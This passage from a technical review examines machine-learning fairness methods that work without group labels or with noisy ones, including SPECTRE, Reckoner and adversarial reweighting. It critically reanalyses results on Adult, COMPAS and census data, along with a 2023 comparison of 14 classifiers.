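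To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped outcome labels at random in the Adult dataset and measured ranking accuracy for women. Both methods deteriorated, but they performed almost equally well until 20% of labels were wrong, which was also the minimum group size set for the robust method. Beyond that point the robust method did much worse than the adversarial one. So the adversary offers some protection against random label errors, but mainly when there are very many.

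Part of the gain on Adult may come from balancing the two outcomes rather than from finding groups. Only 23% of the people in the data have high incomes, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner already classified correctly. Weighting by group alone, with true group labels, gave a ranking accuracy of 88.3% for the smallest group, compared with 87.5% for ordinary training. Weighting by both group and outcome raised it to 93.2%, close to the 94.2% from adversarial reweighting. A developer could therefore try balancing the outcomes first, which needs neither an adversary nor group labels.

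### Accuracy for the worst-off group and parity between groups

Both methods try to make the model as accurate as possible for whichever group it serves worst, while parity criteria compare rates between named groups. These goals can diverge. The lender from the first section makes the right decision for 73% of group A and 84% of group B, so group A is worse off in accuracy even though it gets more loans.

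| Lender's decisions | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Equal opportunity disparity | Demographic parity disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 84% | 0 | 21 points |
| Approve ten more of A's repayers | 83% | 84% | 17 points | 31 points |
| Equalised odds correction | 73% | 72% | 0 | 9 points |

The second row gives the worst-off group its best result but is the furthest from parity. The third row satisfies equalised odds, but predictions don't become more accurate for anyone, and the lowest accuracy falls by a point.

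There is a good argument for the first goal where mistakes harm everyone, as in medical diagnosis. Suppose a model has the same error rate in every group. The model with the lowest possible error rate for its worst-off group cannot exceed that rate in any group. Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, cite this as an advantage over parity. The argument applies to the best possible model, though, which the methods in this section only approximate. It is also weaker in lending, where a wrong approval and a wrong rejection count equally as errors but have very different effects on the applicant.

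The two goals also diverge in experiments. The penalty on disparity in the previous table reduced the difference in false positive rates between women and men to between 2 and 5 points, but on Adult it lowered the worst-off group's ranking accuracy by 3.2 points. The goals do not always conflict, since on the law school data the same penalty gave the worst-off group the best result of any method. Barrainkua and colleagues found that an ensemble of neural networks had the smallest disparities in equal opportunity and demographic parity among methods without group labels. However, it was about 30 points less accurate overall than their own method, so its performance was closer to being equally poor for all groups.

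### Learning from uncertain predictions

Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, aim for parity without group labels. They start from the observation that a classifier's disparities can be largest where it is most confident. On COMPAS, they trained a logistic regression without race and grouped its predictions by confidence. Black and white defendants' error rates differed by at most 13 points when confidence was below 60%, but by 35 to 37 points when it was above 80%. Among these confident predictions, the classifier missed 39% of white reoffenders and 2% of Black ones.

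Their method, Reckoner, therefore lets a model trained on uncertain cases influence one trained on confident cases:

1. A simple classifier splits the training data at 60% confidence, and each part provides the starting point for a neural network.
2. The method adds adjustable noise to the features, so that the networks rely only on the information they need.
3. The high-confidence network labels examples for the low-confidence network, which trains on them briefly and passes what it has learned back.
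4. The high-confidence network also continues to train on the recorded outcomes, to stay accurate.

Ni and colleagues report that Reckoner was consistently more accurate and fairer than earlier methods on COMPAS and a newer version of Adult. They attribute the large disparity among confident predictions to biased outcome labels, which the classifier learns from. But such a disparity can also arise when the labels are unbiased. Suppose a classifier makes 100 confident predictions in each of two groups, and in both groups 90% of its positive predictions and 90% of its negative predictions are right. If it predicts reoffending for 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, it misses 1 of 82 reoffenders in the first group and 9 of 18 in the second. Reckoner may still reduce disparities in such a case, but it would do so by suppressing accurate predictions.

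### Separate classifiers for learned groups

In Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, the aim is that no group should prefer a different classifier. One model divides people into groups according to their features, and each group gets its own classifier. Training adjusts the division and the classifiers together to meet two conditions:

- Rationality: each group's classifier makes no more errors for the group than a single classifier trained on everybody.
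- Envy-freeness: each group's classifier makes no more errors for the group than any other group's classifier would.

The first condition rules out levelling down, which parity allows. It also rules out the result of adversarial reweighting on COMPAS, where the worst-off group did worse than under ordinary training. Cai and colleagues report that on synthetic and real data their method outperformed methods with access to sensitive attributes.

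The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because training can reduce envy by making a classifier worse for people who will never use it. With two groups, the training objective subtracts three points when a person's own classifier is wrong and adds one when the other classifier is wrong. Making the other classifier worse for these people does no harm, but it doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

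A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only the learned groups, which need not correspond to race or sex. Suppose the method divides people by age and raises accuracy from 80% to 84% in both age groups. Accuracy for a minority that makes up 10% of each group could still fall from 70% to 60% if accuracy for everyone else rises from 81% to 87%. Both conditions could hold for the age groups, but the minority would be worse off than with a single classifier.

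### SPECTRE and the census data

Barrainkua and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, is designed to keep the protection of robust training while limiting the influence of outliers. It represents each person by a set of waves calculated from their features. Low-frequency waves change slowly as a feature such as age changes, so they capture broad patterns, while high-frequency waves capture fine detail, including noise. Training covers every population in which the averages of these waves, in combination with the outcomes, stay close to their averages in the training data. The aim is to make the classifier's highest error rate across these populations as low as possible. A few people with wrong labels cannot easily dominate the training, because giving them a lot of weight would move the averages too far.

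The developer must choose the range of frequencies and the permitted deviation, but this doesn't require group labels. For example, the developer can pick the most accurate combination on a validation set. The range strongly affects accuracy on the minority. In a simulation with a 10% minority, a low range produced a classifier that relied almost entirely on the one feature that worked for the majority and was right for only 40% of the minority. A medium range raised this to 80%, and a very high one reduced it to 47% because the classifier learned noise.

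The main test used American Community Survey data to predict employment and whether income exceeded $50,000, with 20 states for each task. SPECTRE had the highest average accuracy for the worst-off group and the smallest variation between states, even compared with methods that used true group labels. Barrainkua and colleagues report that SPECTRE's accuracy was 20 to 40 points higher for the most vulnerable groups and 1 to 4 points lower overall than that of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method.

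The results by race suggest that the size of the gains depends heavily on tiny groups. Each cell shows overall accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-off racial group, averaged over random splits of the data. The SPECTRE figures are for the version tuned for overall accuracy.

| State and task | People in smallest group | Logistic regression | XGBoost | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, employment | 1 | 75.4%, 41.9% | 77.5%, 46.6% | 76.0%, 66.1% |
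| Rhode Island, income | 1 | 78.7%, 61.9% | 79.2%, 59.1% | 76.8%, 73.3% |
| Vermont, income | 2 | 76.4%, 38.4% | 77.7%, 41.9% | 75.8%, 67.1% |
| Montana, income | 3 | 76.5%, 51.0% | 77.8%, 15.2% | 72.9%, 62.5% |
| Connecticut, employment | 8 | 77.3%, 41.2% | 79.3%, 58.0% | 77.5%, 62.7% |
| Michigan, employment | 21 | 77.5%, 61.0% | 79.5%, 65.6% | 77.8%, 64.5% |
| Oregon, employment | 21 | 77.3%, 67.8% | 78.9%, 63.2% | 77.5%, 69.9% |

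In the four states where the smallest group has at most three people, SPECTRE beats the better of the two ordinary methods by 11 to 25 points. In the two states where the smallest group has 21 people, the differences are −1 and +2 points. Accuracy for a group of one person can only be 0% or 100%. XGBoost's result in Montana has a standard deviation of 30.4 points, the value it would have if worst-group accuracy were 0% in four-fifths of the splits and 76% in the rest. The 47-point gain there therefore depends on a few people.

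The evidence that SPECTRE is more reliable than the alternatives is stronger than the evidence for any particular gain. In a statistical test that ranks the methods on every census task, SPECTRE was significantly better than each of the other methods without group labels. Adversarial reweighting did not differ significantly from plain logistic regression, and Hashimoto and colleagues' method was significantly worse than both ordinary methods. However, that method's overall accuracy was close to 50% in most of these states, which on a yes-or-no task suggests that training had failed, perhaps because of the settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the method can work.

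SPECTRE did not help on COMPAS, where its accuracy for the worst-off racial group was between 54% and 59%, depending on the tuning, compared with 59.5% for logistic regression. Barrainkua and colleagues explain that giving a group more weight helps only if the model can learn to predict well for that group. When they trained a separate classifier on each racial group in COMPAS, most of the classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the features predict the outcome too weakly for extra weight to help.

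### Checking whether it worked

Without group labels, a developer cannot tell whether these methods have helped. On COMPAS, adversarial reweighting changed overall ranking accuracy by half a point, while the worst-off group lost three times as much. On the law school data, the worst-off group gained. Lahoti and colleagues could see this difference only because they had kept group labels for evaluation, and they name the difficulty of evaluating without labels as a limitation of all such methods.

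Overall accuracy limits how high the error rate in a large group can be. If 2% of all predictions are wrong, a group that makes up 20% of people has an error rate of at most 10%, even if every mistake falls on its members. But in most states, the classifiers in the census tests were wrong for more than 20% of people, which is enough errors to include every member of a 20% minority.

SPECTRE can calculate a range for each group's error rate in populations that differ somewhat from the training data, but this requires group labels for some people. When Barrainkua and colleagues tested these ranges in Alaska and Hawaii, they left out groups with fewer than 40 labelled people. SPECTRE can calculate a range for the whole population without group labels, but that range mostly reflects the majority.

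A labelled sample for checking can be much smaller than the training data. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 members of the group, or 2,500 randomly chosen people if the group makes up a tenth of the population. With 21 members, the margin is about 17 points. The outcome labels in the sample also have to be right. If they contained the clerk's mistakes from the ten-loan example, a model that had learned to repeat those mistakes would appear to have improved.

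## A comparison of 14 classifiers with noisy group labels

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compares 14 classifiers of four types on the same data, with the same kind of error in the group labels. By contrast, researchers usually test a new fairness method against a few rivals, on datasets and measures they choose. In the comparison, two standard methods that ignore errors in the group labels did as well as the best method designed to handle them. However, the errors were random, the fairness score can hide large disparities, and later studies disagree about several of the methods.

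### Four types of classifier on four datasets

The tasks were to predict who has public health insurance and who has a job (both from Californian census data for 2018), who gets into law school, and which diabetes patients return to hospital. The sensitive attribute was always sex, with two recorded values. Ghosh and colleagues trained each classifier on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

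The researchers then flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, again with ten repetitions at each level. They gave the classifiers the flipped labels but measured fairness with the true ones. Their score averages the differences between women and men in true positive rate and in false positive rate. Zero is ideal, and a positive score means the classifier favours women.

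Two of the seven standard methods are reweighing and the reductions algorithm from the first section, here in its usual "exponentiated gradient" form. The other five are:

- grid search, a variant of the reductions algorithm that tries a fixed set of penalties;
- learned fair representations, which re-encodes the features to hide the group;
- adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second model that tries to guess the group from its predictions;
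- calibrated equalised odds, which changes some predictions while keeping the scores usable as probabilities;
- reject option classification, which changes the least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group.

The study shows its results only in charts, so the table summarises them in words.

| Type | Method | Accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Logistic regression, random forest | Good | Near zero on law school and diabetes data without noise; shifts with noise on three datasets |
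| Standard | Reweighing, exponentiated gradient | Good | Mostly near zero at every noise level |
| Standard | Grid search, adversarial debiasing | Good | Mostly near zero |
| Standard | Learned fair representations | Poor | Mostly near zero |
| Standard | Calibrated equalised odds | Good | Among the two worst without noise; shifts with noise on three datasets |
| Standard | Reject option | Good | Unfair on every dataset at every noise level |
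| Noise-tolerant | Two-stage method for private labels | Good | Mostly near zero |
| Noise-tolerant | Robust training, distance limit | Poor | Mostly near zero |
| Noise-tolerant | Robust training, soft assignments | Poor | Unstable on three datasets |
| Label-free | Adversarial reweighting | Good | Near zero on law school and diabetes data; unstable on insurance, unequal on employment |
| Label-free | Hashimoto and colleagues' robust method | Poor on two datasets | As for adversarial reweighting |

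Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reweighing, exponentiated gradient, the two-stage method and adversarial reweighting did consistently well. They give no numerical rule for choosing these four, and from their description, grid search seems to have done about as well.

The two noise-tolerant robust methods had poor accuracy, as in the earlier results on income and credit data. However, this test could not show any benefit from their robustness, because random flips never produce the worst case they are designed for.

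The case for adversarial reweighting is weaker than for the other three. Without noise, it was stable and fair only on the law school and diabetes data, where ordinary logistic regression was also roughly fair. Its steadiness under noise does not strengthen the case, because it never receives the group label.

The two-stage method's success is also hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues set its privacy level to zero, which they call a medium value, and later tried values from −2 to 2. Since ε cannot be negative, these numbers are presumably logarithms, and zero means ε = 1. At that setting, the method corrects for an error rate of 27%, whatever the flip rate in the experiment, so the correction fits at most one of the noise levels and cannot explain the good scores at the others.

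### How much weight each classifier gives to sex

To explain the differences, Ghosh and colleagues used KernelShap to estimate how much each feature contributed to each classifier's predictions. KernelShap compares a model's predictions with and without information about a feature.

The results explain well why noise affected some classifiers and not others. Flipping a loan applicant's group label can change the decision only if the classifier uses that label. Logistic regression, random forests and calibrated equalised odds gave sex a fairly low weight on the law school data, where noise hardly affected their scores, and a higher weight on the datasets where noise did affect them. Exponentiated gradient and grid search do not receive sex as an input at prediction time, so it ranked last among their features.

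The feature rankings are less convincing as an explanation of poor performance. Reject option, learned fair representations and both noise-tolerant robust methods gave sex more weight than other features, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest this may be why they performed poorly. But they also report that the distance method performed the same at every noise level, which is odd for a classifier that relies heavily on a label that is often wrong. If a classifier gives nearly everyone the same answer, every feature has little influence and the ranking means little. The researchers found no clear link between the full set of feature weights and accuracy or fairness, and they caution that different explanation tools often disagree.

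### A score that can hide large gaps

The fairness score averages the signed differences in true positive rates and false positive rates, so a gap in one can cancel an opposite gap in the other.

| Invented classifier | True positive rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours women | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | +10 points |
| Less accurate for women | 80%, 60% | 10%, 30% | 0 |
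| Perfect for men, a coin flip for women | 100%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 0 |

The last two classifiers violate equalised odds badly but get a perfect score. This is a serious weakness of the score, because a model that works less well for one group tends to have a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate for that group. Averaging the absolute differences would give 20 and 50 points instead.

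Opposite biases can also cancel out between runs. The charts for noisy labels show the average of ten runs, so a classifier that favoured women by 10 points in five runs and men by 10 points in the other five would appear perfectly fair. Because averages can hide instability, Ghosh and colleagues also plotted the individual results at flip rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They found no classifier that became consistently less stable as noise increased.

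Even those plots understate the uncertainty in the tests without noise. Logistic regression gave identical results in all ten runs, which would be very unlikely if each run had used a different split of the data. The spread therefore reflects randomness inside the algorithms but not variation in which people end up in the test data. That variation can matter, as it did when Tomar repeated audits that included the same insurance and employment tasks.

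### What random flips can and cannot test

Group labels with a flip rate of 0.9 are almost as informative as correct ones. With two groups of equal size, a 20-point disparity appears as 16 points at a flip rate of 0.1, disappears at 0.5, and appears as 16 points in the opposite direction at 0.9. Reweighing and exponentiated gradient give the same results if the groups' names are swapped, so for these methods, flip rates from 0.6 to 0.9 repeat the tests from 0.4 down to 0.1. Reject option, however, favors people labeled as members of the disadvantaged group, so at 0.9 it mostly helps members of the advantaged group.

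At a flip rate of 0.5, the group labels contain no information, so reweighing gives everyone a weight of about 1 and becomes ordinary training. Tomar found that reweighing also matched the unadjusted model exactly when no labels were available, in all 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. Exponentiated gradient has almost nothing to correct at 0.5, because two randomly chosen groups have nearly equal error rates. Yet Ghosh and colleagues report that these methods tended to achieve equal odds at every noise level. If that includes 0.5, the fairness at that level cannot have come from the group labels.

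More likely, a classifier without sex as an input would already have been roughly fair on these datasets, at least by this score. Ghosh and colleagues looked for features that could stand in for sex and found no obvious ones. They take this as a sign that adversarial reweighting is strong, but it also means that an ordinary model without sex as an input would have had little information it could use to treat women and men differently. The study did not include such a model, as both of its unconstrained classifiers received sex as a feature.

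Later results for the insurance task support this reading. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures*, a plain linear classifier trained on Californian data had similar true positive rates for women and men. In California, the lower rate averaged 94% of the higher one. Across eight states, a statistical test detected a difference in 6.5% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among five racial groups in California, the lowest rate was 74% of the highest, so the 14 classifiers would have had a much larger gap to correct if the comparison had been by race.

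The equivalence that Mozannar and colleagues proved for random errors also predicts that standard methods will tolerate moderate noise if they make decisions without using the group label. It does not cover errors that depend on features, such as those of surname and address proxies. Ghosh and colleagues flipped labels at random to imitate inference tools, but their experiment is a better guide to labels randomised for privacy.

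The choice of methods also limits the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues left out the corrected constraints of Celis and colleagues because the available code supported demographic parity and false discovery rates but not the fairness score used in the study. They also left out the rescaled tolerance of Lamy and colleagues, perhaps the simplest remedy for randomly flipped group labels. Both would have been natural comparisons for the two-stage method. Four of the methods tested can handle only two groups, so the study could not examine several races or combinations of race and sex.

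### Later comparisons

Each later test covers only some of the 14 methods. In most of these tests, standard methods keep some of their benefit when a minority of labels are wrong. But the tests show more damage from noise than Ghosh and colleagues found.

The 2026 study with the insurance data also flipped 20% of the training labels in Adult, where the difference between women and men is larger. It used 100 random samples and correct labels for testing. The table shows the lower group's true positive rate divided by the higher group's, and how often a statistical test detected a difference between the two.

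| Method | Ratio, correct labels | Ratio, 20% flipped | Difference detected, correct labels | Difference detected, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.83 | 0.83 | 76% | 76% |
| Reductions algorithm | 0.94 | 0.90 | 12% | 33% |
| Limit on covariance between sex and score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 6% | 8% |
| The study's own method | 0.95 | 0.95 | 8% | 13% |

The reductions algorithm kept about two-thirds of its improvement. The covariance method kept almost all of its improvement, perhaps because predictions that have zero covariance with the true label also have zero covariance with a randomly flipped one, so a strict limit needs no rescaling.

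Noise did more damage in two experiments described earlier, one by Wu and colleagues and the other in *FairSplit*. In *FairSplit*, flipping 30% of the labels did more harm than removing 70% of them. With 70% removed, the demographic parity disparity still fell from 52.8 points to 46.5.

The sharpest disagreement is over methods that don't use group labels. Kenfack and colleagues tested both label-free methods from the 2023 study alongside exponentiated gradient. Each table cell shows accuracy, followed by the disparities for demographic parity and equalised odds in percentage points.

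| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 85.1%, 17.1, 9.1 | 68.1%, 28.5, 32.5 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 85.0%, 17.3, 9.7 | 67.2%, 29.0, 32.0 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' robust method | 82.3%, 18.4, 10.5 | 67.2%, 28.2, 29.6 |
| Exponentiated gradient, predicted labels | 82.9%, 0.9, 1.9 | 63.4%, 4.9, 8.0 |

Adversarial reweighting left both disparities almost unchanged on both datasets. This is expected, because the method aims to improve accuracy for the worst-off group, but the result contradicts the impression from 2023 that the method can replace group labels when the goal is equal error rates. Another method that works without group labels, which sorts people into clusters and adds examples to the small ones, more than doubled the equalised odds disparity on Adult, to 19.6 points.

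Exponentiated gradient worked well with predicted labels. The errors in these labels depend on features, so the result is better evidence of the method's robustness than any number of tests with randomly flipped labels. But the result applies only to these two predictors, and on COMPAS the remaining equalised odds disparity was twice as large as with true labels.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested eight standard methods, six of them from the 2023 study, on a different kind of noise. They replaced the training data with artificial records that satisfy differential privacy, which distorts features and outcomes as well as group labels. Over 20 random seeds on each of four datasets, the ranking changed considerably:

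- Reject option was among the best methods, after being unfair throughout in 2023.
- Reweighing reliably reduced disparities, especially in demographic parity, but lost some accuracy.
- Exponentiated gradient stayed accurate but reduced disparities only moderately, and grid search hardly reduced them.
- Learned fair representations was again inaccurate, and on COMPAS it sometimes failed to produce usable training data.

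Reject option and the equalised odds method of Hardt and colleagues did best partly because they were given correct group labels. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned them on real records with correct labels and tested them on real people whose group was known, whereas the 2023 study used flipped labels at decision time. Tuning them on private data instead did not change the ranking, but the labels at decision time were still correct. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reject option was already unfair in the 2023 study before any labels were flipped. It may have overcorrected, since it decides uncertain cases in favour of the disadvantaged group and some of the 2023 datasets had little disparity between women and men to begin with.
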